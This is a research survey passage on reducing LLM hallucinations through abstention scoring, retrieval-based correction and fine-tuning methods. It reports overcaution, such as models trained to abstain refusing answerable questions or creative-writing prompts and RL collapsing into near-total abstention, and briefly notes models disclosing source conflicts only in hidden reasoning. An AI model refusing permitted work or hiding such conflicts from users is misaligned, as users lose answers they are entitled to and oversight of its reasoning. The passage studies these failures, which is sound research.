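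Recall Rewrite also made the model refuse some requests it could have handled. On a set of questions, half of them unanswerable because they involved invented things, the fine-tuned model refused 79% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 51% after fine-tuning on the original examples. But 37% of its refusals were to answerable questions, up from 32%. In a test of instruction following, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, most of which asked for creative writing. Its average over four general tests, which include math and coding, was 68.9, compared with 69.8 for ordinary fine-tuning.

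### How sure a model should be before it answers

A model should withhold more answers when a mistake would do more harm, so it should be more cautious about a drug dose than a pub quiz question. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the penalty for a mistake in the question itself. Each question gives a confidence threshold *t* and a scoring rule, under which a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

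If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60% sure should expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. At 90%, it should expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. A blind guess at a birthday would lose almost 3 points on average.

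Ordinary accuracy scores correspond to a threshold of zero. A wrong answer scores the same as an abstention, so even a blind guess at a birthday gains 1/365 of a point on average. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know," and the other gave only partial credit.

The researchers tested their rule on 4,326 factual questions with four models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple method to reduce hallucination, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. But when the question stated a 1-point penalty for each error, the same method raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55.

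Stating the penalty also helped without the consistency check. With a 1-point penalty, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question included the penalty. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering.

### When the penalty becomes a training reward

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that using the scoring rule as an RL reward to fix this overconfidence can teach a model to abstain on questions it can answer. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average.

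They then tested it on 500 other questions that it usually got right. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would attempt an answer fell from almost 100% to under 1%. When forced to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right. The model kept answering these easier questions when they removed the reward signal from the hard ones, so the hard questions had taught it a general habit of abstaining.

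The habit of abstaining is difficult to undo because the training effects that could reverse it almost vanish as the model approaches total abstention. If *p* is the probability that the model attempts an answer, the reward's effect on that choice is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, but only about 0.001 when *p* is 0.1%. The KL penalty should move the model back toward its original behavior, but the same factor weakens it.

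GRPO can also remove the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose a group contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the wrong answer an advantage of −2.65, whether the penalty is 1, 3 or 9 points. If that answer were right, its advantage would be +2.65. The model therefore learns to answer when it is more than 50% sure, even if the developer set the threshold at 75% or 90%. This happens once the model abstains so often that few groups contain more than one attempt.

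*KARL* (2026) also describes an early collapse into abstention under fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and learning stops, as it does when every answer is wrong. Wei and colleagues used the same three rewards but avoided the collapse. Che and colleagues suggest that the questions in such successful runs may have been easy enough that answering received a higher average reward than abstaining. The collapse is also not always permanent. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, it lasted about 6,000 steps before the model started answering again.

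Adjusting the rewards may help. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Che and colleagues propose a more basic change. During training, the model must always answer and also report its confidence *c*, a number from 0 to 1. The reward is

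α*Y* + 1 − (*Y* − *c*)²,

where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. The developer applies a threshold only after training, and can change it without retraining.

The weight α has to be greater than 1, or the model may earn more from an answer that is certain to be wrong than from its best attempt. If α is zero, a model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.79 on average when it reports 30% confidence, but it could earn 1 by giving a certainly wrong answer and reporting zero confidence. If α is 2, the best attempt earns 1.39 on average, while the wrong answer still earns 1.

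In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this training raised accuracy from 43% to 69%. The share of questions for which the confidence score passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The researchers took these scores from a probe and did not test whether the method works when the model states its confidence in words.

### What abstention removes and what it costs

One objection is that withholding a claim doesn't correct it. A model that always abstained would make no errors but would be useless, so a lower error rate alone doesn't show that a model has improved.

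A user who asks for Kalai's birthday and gets "I don't know" has no false date to act on. Abstaining also lets a model make fewer errors than the minimum Kalai and colleagues proved for calibrated models. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how many right answers the model withholds along with the wrong ones. The table shows this tradeoff, calculated from the studies' figures.

| Training and test | Right answers or claims lost | Wrong or unsupported ones removed | Removed for each one lost |
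|---|---|---|---|
| Three-level reward, Llama 3.1 8B, short questions | 1.1 points | 32.6 points | 30 |
| Document-based reward, Qwen3 8B, PopQA | 2.4 points | 44.4 points | 18 |
| Document-based reward, Qwen3 8B, biographies | 0.2 per biography | 16.2 per biography | about 80 |
| Recall Rewrite, Qwen3 4B, 500 biographies | 2,500 | about 7,000 | 2.8 |

The studies used different models and questions, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. But even Recall Rewrite, which has the least favorable ratio, is worth using if an unsupported claim does more than about 36% as much harm as a supported claim does good. Unsupported claims in medical or legal advice easily exceed that threshold, but they may not in brainstorming, where a user can easily discard a bad suggestion.

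These models still guess too often. After training, Qwen3 8B was right on only 40% of the PopQA questions it answered. If a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one, and an abstention scored zero, the model would score higher by abstaining on every question.

The objection is strongest for recall failures, where abstaining gives up an answer that the model might have recovered. Qwen3 8B's accuracy when forced to guess suggests that training it to abstain did not erase such facts, so a developer can still try to elicit them. When the model lacks the fact, an abstention at least gives the system a reason to look for the answer elsewhere, which a confident false date would not.

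## Correcting an answer with retrieved evidence

A document can supply a fact that a model's weights lack. If a web page states Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, a model with that page in its input only has to copy the date into its answer. Chen, Asai and colleagues used web pages only to compute a training reward.

### One answer, step by step

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, discuss a short answer about India's 7th Central Pay Commission, which reviewed the pay of government employees. A language model had written that Justice Ashok Kumar Mathur headed the commission, then added, "It was created in 2014 and submitted its report in 2016." A typical system would correct this answer in six steps:

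1. **Split the answer into claims.** There are three: Mathur headed the commission, it was created in 2014, and it submitted its report in 2016.
2. **Make each claim stand alone.** A search engine can't tell what "it" refers to, so the last claim becomes "India's 7th Central Pay Commission submitted its report in 2016."
3. **Search for evidence.** The system asks when the commission submitted its report. Leaving 2016 out of the question makes it less likely to find only pages that repeat the mistake.
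4. **Compare the claims with the evidence.** One page states that the commission, chaired by Mathur, began in February 2014 and reported on 19 November 2015. This supports two claims and contradicts the third.
5. **Revise only what the evidence contradicts.** The system changes 2016 to 2015 and leaves the rest alone.
6. **Check again.** A second pass looks for errors that the revision missed or introduced.

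The model only has to detect that two dates conflict and replace one with the other, which it can do without having learned when the commission reported.

### RARR and CRITIC

RARR, built by Gao and colleagues, was an early version of this procedure that works on any model's output. It has Google's PaLM model write questions covering everything in the passage that needs checking, instead of splitting the text into claims. It runs a Google search for each question and keeps the most relevant four-sentence extract. PaLM then judges whether the passage and the extract imply the same answer to the question, and edits the passage only if they don't. The system rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the text.

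The comparison before each edit prevents needless changes. When the researchers removed it, PaLM edited a passage that said ocean currents had brought the crown-of-thorns starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. It changed the cause to ships' ballast water because a retrieved page named ballast water as a common route for invasive marine species in general.

Human raters checked how many sentences the evidence fully supported. For PaLM's answers to factual questions, RARR raised that share from 35% to 43%, and 90% of the revisions kept the original intent. An older editing system reached 48% but kept the intent in only 16% of cases, often by shrinking the passage to one sentence. Its version of the pay commission answer was fully supported but stated only that the commission was created in 2014.

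Gou, Shao and colleagues introduced another early system, CRITIC, in 2023. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop in which the model writes a search query, reads the results, revises its answer and finally picks the most plausible version. The paper also describes RAC, a system by Li and Flanigan that splits the answer into claims and corrects each one using the documents retrieved for it.

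### How FactCorrector weighs the evidence

A single retrieved page may be wrong or irrelevant, so FactCorrector, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues released in January 2026, considers all the pages together. It works as follows:

1. A model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each one to stand alone.
2. For each claim, the system runs a Google search and keeps the top three results, with up to 4,000 characters from each page.
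3. A model judges whether each page supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither, and how likely that judgment is to be right. It also compares pages with each other.
4. The system combines these judgments into a probability that each claim is true. Every claim starts at 0.5, while a page from a reliable source starts with a 0.99 probability of being true. Claims that end above 0.5 count as true, those below 0.5 as false, and those at exactly 0.5 as unverified. A claim that no page supports or contradicts stays at 0.5.
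5. A model rewrites the answer. It receives the false claims with every page connected to them, and a list of unverified claims to remove.
6. The system measures factual precision again. It keeps the new version only if precision has risen, and repeats the process until precision reaches a target or stops improving.

### What evidence adds to revision

The researchers tested FactCorrector on 183 biographies that ChatGPT had written and compared it with two simpler methods. In one, the model rewrote the biography from memory. In the other, it rewrote the biography using pages retrieved for the question as a whole, with instructions to ignore its prior knowledge. The table shows the average share of claims that Google results supported.

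| Model doing the revision | Original | From memory | From pages on the question | FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 76% | 93% | 91% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 64% | 72% | 86% | 87% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 72% | 71% | 79% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56% | 33% | 79% | 75% |

Revising biographies from memory lowered gpt-oss-120b's precision by 23 percentage points, while FactCorrector raised it by 19. The original biographies contained about 16 claims on average, and the versions revised from memory contained 36. These averages imply that supported claims rose from about 9 to 12 and unsupported ones from about 7 to 24. FactCorrector's versions contained 28 claims, about 21 of them supported. They still had about 7 unsupported claims, so precision rose mainly because the revision added supported claims.

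The comparison varied more than the evidence. The prompt for revising from memory didn't flag any claims and told the model not to copy the original answer, which encouraged it to write a new one. Each model also graded its own revisions, which is why the same biographies have different original scores. FactCorrector had an advantage because it decided what to fix using the same tool that scored the results.

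Having evidence seems to matter more than the method of using it. On biographies, FactCorrector showed no statistically significant advantage over RAC or over simply rewriting from retrieved pages for any of the four models. Both alternatives scored higher than FactCorrector on gpt-oss-120b.

Revising from memory did much better on everyday questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five." It raised precision by an average of 17 percentage points, compared with 21 for FactCorrector. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that the models had seen similar answers in training, since the forum is public. The errors may also have been easy to spot, because the researchers had prompted Mixtral to write half of the dataset's answers with deliberate mistakes. One of these answers claimed that Satoshi Nakamoto, the creator of Bitcoin, stayed anonymous by using his real name, an error a model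 can fix without looking anything up.

### What happens to the claims that were right

People checked 30 of FactCorrector's revisions of the Reddit answers. The original answers had an average of 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 right ones. The system corrected 67.4% of the wrong claims. It preserved 60.9% of the right claims in full and 9.2% in part, and lost 27.7%.

At these rates, revising an average answer corrects about 1.6 wrong claims and leaves 0.6 wrong. It keeps about 2.7 right claims intact and loses 1.2. The revised answer has about 4.2 right claims, including the corrected ones, compared with 4.4 before. The share of right claims would rise from 66% to 87% if the revision simply left out the lost claims, but only to 70% if it made them all false. These estimates ignore any claims that the revision added, and the rates varied widely between answers.

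At the same rates, revision would do more harm to a better answer. In a text with 90 right claims and 10 wrong ones, it would correct about 7 wrong claims and lose 25 right ones. FactCorrector keeps only versions with higher precision, which offers some protection, but precision can rise even when many right claims disappear. In a separate test on history answers, where Llama 3.3 70B rated 89% of the claims as supported before revision, FactCorrector raised precision by only three points.

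### Finding the error first

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark that measures error detection, localization and correction separately. Models planted errors, such as a wrong name, date or place, in true passages from Wikipedia and question-answering datasets. Each tested model then had to decide whether a passage contained an error, quote the wrong words and supply the right ones.

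The table shows results for English passages. "Uncertain" earned half credit for detection, so always answering "uncertain" would score 50%. The localization score combines the share of errors a model found with the share of its flags that were right. The last column covers only errors that the model located.

| Model | Detection | Localization | Located errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 73% | 86% |
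| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72% | 47% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 43% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 25% | 40% |
| Qwen3 8B | 54% | 25% | 15% |

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B had the same localization score, but Llama corrected a far larger share of the errors it found. Qwen could often point to a wrong name or date but not supply the right one, as would be expected if it lacked the knowledge. Some of the difference may also come from the two models locating different errors.

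Qiu and colleagues then gave five Qwen3 models web search results. The models got better at detecting, locating and correcting errors, and they answered "uncertain" less often. Search generally helped more than letting the models think before answering. The weaker models gained the most, but with search they could still do worse than the best models without it. The researchers attribute this to poor search results and to weaker models' difficulty in using good ones.

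Planted errors are easier to score than natural ones because the original text contains the correct version. They may differ from the mistakes models make themselves, but models that detected more planted errors also detected more natural ones in a separate set of 400 texts.

### Fixing one claim without contradicting the rest

Correcting claims one at a time can make an answer contradict itself. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a model's answer was that Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR changed five fingers to four but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand.

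*SERC* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious case. A model asked about Fernando da Costa Novaes, a Brazilian ornithologist, wrote the biography of a footballer. When the system corrected individual claims, it described him as an ornithologist and former attacking midfielder.

SERC, published in May 2026, tries to prevent this by first checking that the answer and the search results are about the same person or thing. If they aren't, the model starts again from the search results. If they are, the system splits each sentence into claims and runs one search for the whole sentence, which needs fewer searches than checking every claim separately. It corrects claims that the evidence contradicts and deletes those for which it finds no evidence. The model then rewrites each sentence from the remaining claims, without seeing the original wording, so that it doesn't repeat the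 mistakes.

Kim and colleagues tested SERC on biographies written by two fairly small models. They compared it with RARR and Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes and answers its own checking questions without retrieval. The numbers of supported and unsupported claims in this table are calculated from the averages they report.

| Model and method | Share of claims supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
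|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 60% | 14.3 | 9.6 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 56% | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| RARR | 80% | 18.4 | 4.6 |
| SERC | 86% | 15.9 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 49% | 10.3 | 10.9 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 46% | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| RARR | 76% | 16.2 | 5.0 |
| SERC | 81% | 18.4 | 4.2 |

Both retrieval methods removed more than half of the unsupported claims and increased the number of supported ones. Training a model to abstain usually also removed more than half of the unsupported claims, but did not increase the number of supported ones. For Llama, RARR kept more supported claims while SERC left fewer unsupported ones, so the choice between them depends on the purpose of the answer.

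The researchers also ran SERC without retrieval on 20 biographies. In this setting, splitting, checking and rewriting did not improve factual precision. The share of supported claims fell slightly, from 68% to 67% for Llama and from 54.3% to 53.7% for Qwen.

### When the search finds nothing relevant

When a system finds no evidence for a claim, it can either keep the claim or remove it. RARR usually keeps it, so some false claims survive. FactCorrector and SERC remove it, which can also delete true claims that few web pages mention. These can be common knowledge as well as obscure facts. Gao and colleagues found it hard to retrieve support for the statement that video games require electricity, because people rarely write it down.

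Irrelevant pages can also stop a model from answering questions it can answer without them. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model three true but off-topic passages and told it to answer only from them. It abstained in all 147 runs, although it answered 83.7% of questions correctly without any passages. With ordinary search results, it scored about six points lower than it did with none. Without passages, for example, it correctly said that Colin Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers, but with them, it replied that it didn't have enough information. The model was following its instructions, and the test without passages necessarily used a different instruction. When a model abstains, a developer can detect this failure by asking the question again without documents.

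Irrelevant pages can also have the opposite effect. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that models recognized the limits of their knowledge fairly well when they had no documents or helpful ones. With unhelpful documents, they became overconfident, but they also sometimes refused questions they could have answered.

### When the source is wrong or out of date

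If the source is wrong, the correction can introduce an error and provide a citation for it. RARR once changed a correct statement that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* had aired on NBC after finding a page that advertised the series on MeTV, a channel that showed reruns years later. Such an error is hard to notice because the revised claim matches its source.

The wording of the search can also favor outdated information. One passage stated that California grows more peaches than Georgia or any other state. When Gao and colleagues searched for that sentence, they found an article that supported it. When they searched for "Which state produces the most peaches?" they found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

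*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested whether small models could recognize a bad source. The models read five passages per question, with instructions to abstain if the evidence was missing or misleading. Replacing two of five useful passages with ones that lacked the answer only lowered accuracy on the questions the models answered from 56.9% to 54.9%. In another condition, the researchers replaced the right answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one and added four passages that contained no answer. The instructions to abstain did not reliably protect the models from the false passage.

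A bad source does the most damage when the model lacks the fact, which is also when the model most needs retrieval. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) tested models on conflicting evidence in several languages and found the lowest accuracy where they had no reliable knowledge of their own. A model that knows when a television series aired can question a page that gives the wrong channel, but a model that has never seen Kalai's birthday has no reason to doubt any date a page gives.

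One safeguard is to require agreement between sources. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) checked 100 news summaries against the original article, Wikipedia and a web search. Two models from different companies rated how strongly the evidence contradicted each claim, and the system revised a claim only if their average rating passed a threshold. It left all 43 accurate summaries unchanged but corrected few of the other 57. An automatic measure of how much those 57 contradicted the correct summaries fell only from 72 to 69 out of 100. With a different model extracting and rewriting the claims, the system made no edits at all.

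### When the evidence contradicts what the model learned

Retrieved evidence is useful only if the model accepts it over a wrong answer from training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that models changed their answers about 96% of the time after reading one well-written passage that contradicted those answers. But models tended to keep their original answer if they saw evidence for it before the contradicting document. When a system retrieves several pages, their order may therefore affect whether the model corrects its answer.

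Retrieved text may be least effective at correcting the facts that most need updating. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were least likely to adopt answers from retrieved text for facts that change over time, such as who holds an office. Whether a fact changes predicted this resistance better than how widely known the fact is. In these cases, the model still gives the old answer even though the retrieved page contains the new one.

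A system that accepts new evidence too readily can also change claims that were already correct. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested FactCorrector and RAC on 100 true claims, each paired with one passage that supported it and one that contradicted it. The systems should have left every claim alone. FactCorrector preserved the meaning of 87 claims with Mixtral but only 60 with Llama 3.3 70B, while RAC preserved 87 and 77, respectively. Not every change was an error, because the judge also counted added or missing details as changes in meaning.

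A model may choose correctly between its own knowledge and the retrieved evidence without telling the user that the two conflict. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tests for this by giving models evidence that contradicts facts they reliably know. It then checks whether they mention the conflict in their answer or only in their reasoning, which a user may never see.

### When the evidence answers only part of the question

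A page can be accurate and relevant but too vague to answer the question. For example, it might state only that a patient took a beta blocker when the question asks which drug. *CLADE* (2026) tests models on medical texts that name only the broader category of the answer. Such texts can lead models to guess a specific answer instead of abstaining. When the models had to write the answer themselves, none got the exact answer from these texts.

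Partial evidence can also cover the right subject but omit the detail needed to answer the question. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a model that answered a question about a company's fundraising even though the retrieved text had information about 2018 but nothing about fundraising. In another example, a model lacked a financial figure and calculated an answer from what it had learned in training.

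Unsupported claims are harder to detect when a question has several parts. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) scores each part separately. When told to use only the material provided, models mostly stopped inventing answers to the parts it didn't cover. The main remaining problem was that they answered a covered part correctly, then added a claim that the material didn't support. Because the rest of the answer is accurate and well sourced, the reader can't tell which sentence has no source. A single score for the whole answer can also hide the problem, and whether two models appeared to differ could depend on which model judged them.

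Checking the revised answer claim by claim should catch many of these additions. RARR bases its edits on questions it writes at the start, so it has no step for checking claims that the edits add. FactCorrector splits the revised answer into claims again, but it uses the result to score the whole answer, so it can accept a revision that adds a false claim if precision rises.

### What the checking costs

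Correcting an answer takes far more computation than writing it. With Llama 3 8B, SERC used an average of 39,492 tokens per biography, and RARR used 29,658. The model could write at most 512 tokens at a time, so SERC processed at least 77 tokens for every token in the original answer. Searching separately for every claim took 72,634 tokens and supported a smaller share of the claims than SERC did, but Kim and colleagues ran that comparison on only 20 biographies.

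The number of model calls FactCorrector makes grows with the number of claims multiplied by the number of pages. An answer with 15 claims and three different pages for each has 45 pages, so comparing every claim with every page takes 675 calls, and the system has to evaluate the answer again after revising it. Xie and Ni's system took about a minute per news summary, which might suit an article awaiting publication but would be slow for a chatbot.

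Carnerero-Cano and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on about 14,000 corrections that FactCorrector had produced, so that it could correct an answer in one call. The model improved answers to Reddit questions similar to those in its training data, but its average gain on biographies was close to zero. It may have learned how to revise an answer without learning the facts it needed about new people.

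A system can also save computation by searching for evidence only on claims flagged by a detector that needs little compute. At the error rates of Obeso and colleagues' strongest probe, a system checking 900 correct claims and 100 wrong ones would search for evidence on 162 claims instead of 1,000, but it would never check 28 of the wrong ones.

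## Teaching missing facts in fine-tuning without damaging known ones

Retrieval supplies a fact only while the document is in the model's input. To make the fact available without a search, a developer has to change the weights, and the most obvious way is to include the fact in the example answers for supervised fine-tuning. But this can make the model worse at answering questions it used to get right.

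### New facts are learned slowly, and at a cost

Gekhman and colleagues measured this side effect in 2024, in the study that introduced SLiCK. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on questions about 12 kinds of fact, such as where a place is located. The training sets were all the same size but differed in the share of facts that the model did not already know. The test questions covered other facts, which the model could only have learned in pre-training. A lower score therefore meant that fine-tuning had made the model worse at using what it already knew.

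The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Its test score usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Leaving out the unknown examples hardly changed the score at that point, but they did clear harm by 50 passes, when the model had learned every training answer. With a training set that was half unknown, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8%.

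A simple formula fitted the results well:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*,

where *K* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and *U* is the same for unknown facts. If half the training set is unknown, learning all of it should cost about 4.2 points, which matches the observed drop.

The model also got worse at recalling kinds of facts that were not in the training data. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places could make it worse at naming an organization's founder. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was probably learning to give answers it had no basis for. When they replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know," long training no longer lowered accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer.

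Neither remedy helps a developer who needs the model to learn the new facts. Stopping training early leaves most of them unlearned, and training the model to say "I don't know" doesn't teach them at all. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model.

### Staying close to an earlier copy of the model

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, looked for a way to teach new facts while preserving old ones. They fine-tuned each model on 8,000 facts it reliably knew and 8,000 it did not. They then tested it on *held-out facts*, which it knew before fine-tuning but was not trained on.

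Qwen2.5 1.5B quickly learned the question format, and its accuracy on held-out facts peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. A model trained only on known facts finished at 95.8%, so the new facts rather than fine-tuning in general caused the loss. Two larger models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, finished 11 to 12 points below the same models trained only on known facts. Accuracy fell more on facts that a model recalled only some of the time, dropping from about 64% to 43% in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

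Such a loss can easily outweigh the gain. The small model learned about 7,570 of the 8,000 new facts. If it had known more than about 50,000 similar facts and lost 15% of them, it would have forgotten more facts than it learned.

The researchers reduced the loss with *self-distillation*, which penalizes a model for moving away from an earlier copy of itself. They first trained the model on the known facts for one pass, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy as the "teacher." They then trained the model on all 16,000 facts with

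loss = task loss + λ × distillation loss.

The task loss is the usual penalty for giving the training answer a low probability. The distillation loss compares the model's probabilities with the teacher's. At each token, it is

τ² × Σ *t*ᵢ log(*t*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ),

where *t*ᵢ is the probability that the teacher gives to token *i*, *s*ᵢ is the probability that the model in training gives to it, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. This is zero when the two agree. The weight λ, set to 1, controls how strongly the teacher holds the model back. The temperature τ, set to 0.5, sharpens both sets of probabilities before the comparison, so that likely tokens count for more.

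A model can still learn a fact that its teacher gets wrong. Suppose the new fact is that a certain town is in Greece, but the teacher gives Italy 40%, Spain 30%, Greece 10% and other countries 20%. The task loss alone would push Greece toward 100%. With λ and τ both set to 1, the total loss for this one word is lowest at the average of that target and the teacher's probabilities, which puts Greece at 55%, Italy at 20% and Spain at 15%. Greece becomes the model's top answer, while the other countries keep half the probability the teacher gave them.

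The table compares this method with others on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. LoRA trains a small add-on to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to the weights that seem to matter most for known facts.

| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.8% | 82.6% |
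| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known facts only | None taught | 95.8% |

Self-distillation cut the fall from the 93% peak to about two points and lowered the score on new facts by only about one point. Of the teachers tested, a copy of the model frozen before any fine-tuning slowed learning and protected the old facts least, perhaps because it hindered the model from learning the question format.

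Training only the attention layers, which carry information between the words of a text, protected the held-out facts even better. The model still learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, so this method suits a developer who wants to teach a task without adding facts. Training only the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, did as much damage as ordinary fine-tuning. In the two larger models, the researchers had to train only one type of attention weight, rather than all of them, to protect old facts.

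### A test on ordinary instruction data

Fine-tuning data rarely consists of thousands of bare facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers. They measured the damage with 229 questions about facts the model already knew.

With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on these questions rose from 82.0% to 86.9% after three passes, then fell to 79.5% after five. It finished at 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% when only the attention layers were trained. Ordinary fine-tuning finished only 2.6 points, or about six questions, below the original model, though the researchers emphasize its 7.4-point drop from the peak.

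A judge model preferred the self-distilled model's answers to the reference answers 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% for ordinary fine-tuning and 47.2% for attention-only training. The original model's score varied by two points between repeated tests, so self-distillation and ordinary fine-tuning did about equally well. Kaplan and colleagues did not report how many of Alpaca's new facts the models learned. The Alpaca results therefore support self-distillation as a way to protect old facts, but the evidence that it also lets a model learn new ones comes from the simpler question sets.

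### Why new facts damage old ones

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations:

- **Imitation.** By imitating answers it doesn't know, the model learns to guess. Any unknown facts should then cause similar damage.
- **Limited capacity.** New facts take up space that old ones need. Damage should grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about.
- **Interference.** A change to the weights that stores a new fact also affects facts about similar things. Damage should be greatest when the new names resemble familiar ones.

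To separate these, the researchers taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the countries of invented places. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena," from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee." The questions and training were otherwise the same, and the number of new facts ranged from 1,000 to one million.

The model learned all the new facts in both versions, but accuracy on held-out facts fell by 39 points with a million name-like places and by about four with a million identifiers. Limited capacity can't explain this difference, because with identifiers the model learned a million new facts without losing many old ones. Imitation alone can't explain it either, because it would have caused similar damage in both versions.

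But imitation could still play a part. Identifiers that start with "Loc_" look nothing like real place names, so the model could have learned to guess only when it saw an identifier. To test cases in between, the researchers replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. With 10,000 new facts, the loss was 2.1 points for identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 points for the two mixtures, and 10.3 points for unchanged invented names. The loss was larger when the model's internal representations of the names, before training, were more like those of real cities. Interference would produce this gradual increase, but so might a habit of guessing that spreads more easily to similar names.

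Kaplan and colleagues explain interference by treating the model as a memory that links subjects to answers. The model represents each subject, such as Milan, as a list of numbers called a *key*. When training teaches it that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" as an answer for Milan changes by approximately

learning rate × answer term × overlap between the two keys.

The answer term measures how strongly the update favors "Greece." Since the keys for Bergadena and Milan overlap a lot, the update also makes the model more likely to answer "Greece" for Milan. After enough such updates, "Greece" can overtake "Italy." Facts should survive more updates when the model prefers the correct answer by a wide margin over the next-best one, which fits the greater losses among facts it recalled only some of the time.

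The theory correctly predicts the order of the four kinds of name, but it explains the effect of the number of facts less well. In the theory, the risk of forgetting depends on the sum of the squared overlaps. The average similarity to real cities was 0.45 for identifiers and 0.71 for name-like places. By that measure, a million identifiers should produce about 40 times as much total overlap as 10,000 name-like places, but the identifiers did less damage. Kaplan and colleagues describe the theory as qualitative.

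Further tests suggest that self-distillation works by reducing interference. Ordinary fine-tuning on name-like places changed the model's representations of held-out places by about 11%. Self-distillation changed them by only 5%, as did ordinary fine-tuning on identifiers. The distillation penalty also worked when applied only to the 76 tokens the teacher gave the highest probability at each position, but applying it to 76 random tokens didn't help.

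### When one kind of fact is entirely new

The damage also depends on whether the training data includes known facts of the same kind. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, field of study and university. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the facts for 2,000 of them in an extra round of pre-training, then used half of these people as known examples in fine-tuning and kept the other half for testing. The facts for the remaining 1,000 people served as the unknown ones.

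In one experiment, the fine-tuning data contained only unknown people for one attribute, such as university, and only known people for the other three. Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for the test people. It also fell by a smaller amount for the other attributes and for real facts from Wikidata.

The researchers then varied the share of unknown people for that attribute. When they kept the remaining known examples in the training data, accuracy declined slowly until unknown people became the majority. When they removed the known examples, even a small number of unknown ones severely damaged accuracy. Adding a few facts of a completely new kind may therefore do more harm than their number suggests.

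These models were usually trained for only three passes over the training data. Dang and colleagues say 20 passes are enough to learn most of the facts, so the damage may appear before the model has learned much. If so, stopping early may protect old facts less than it did in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments.

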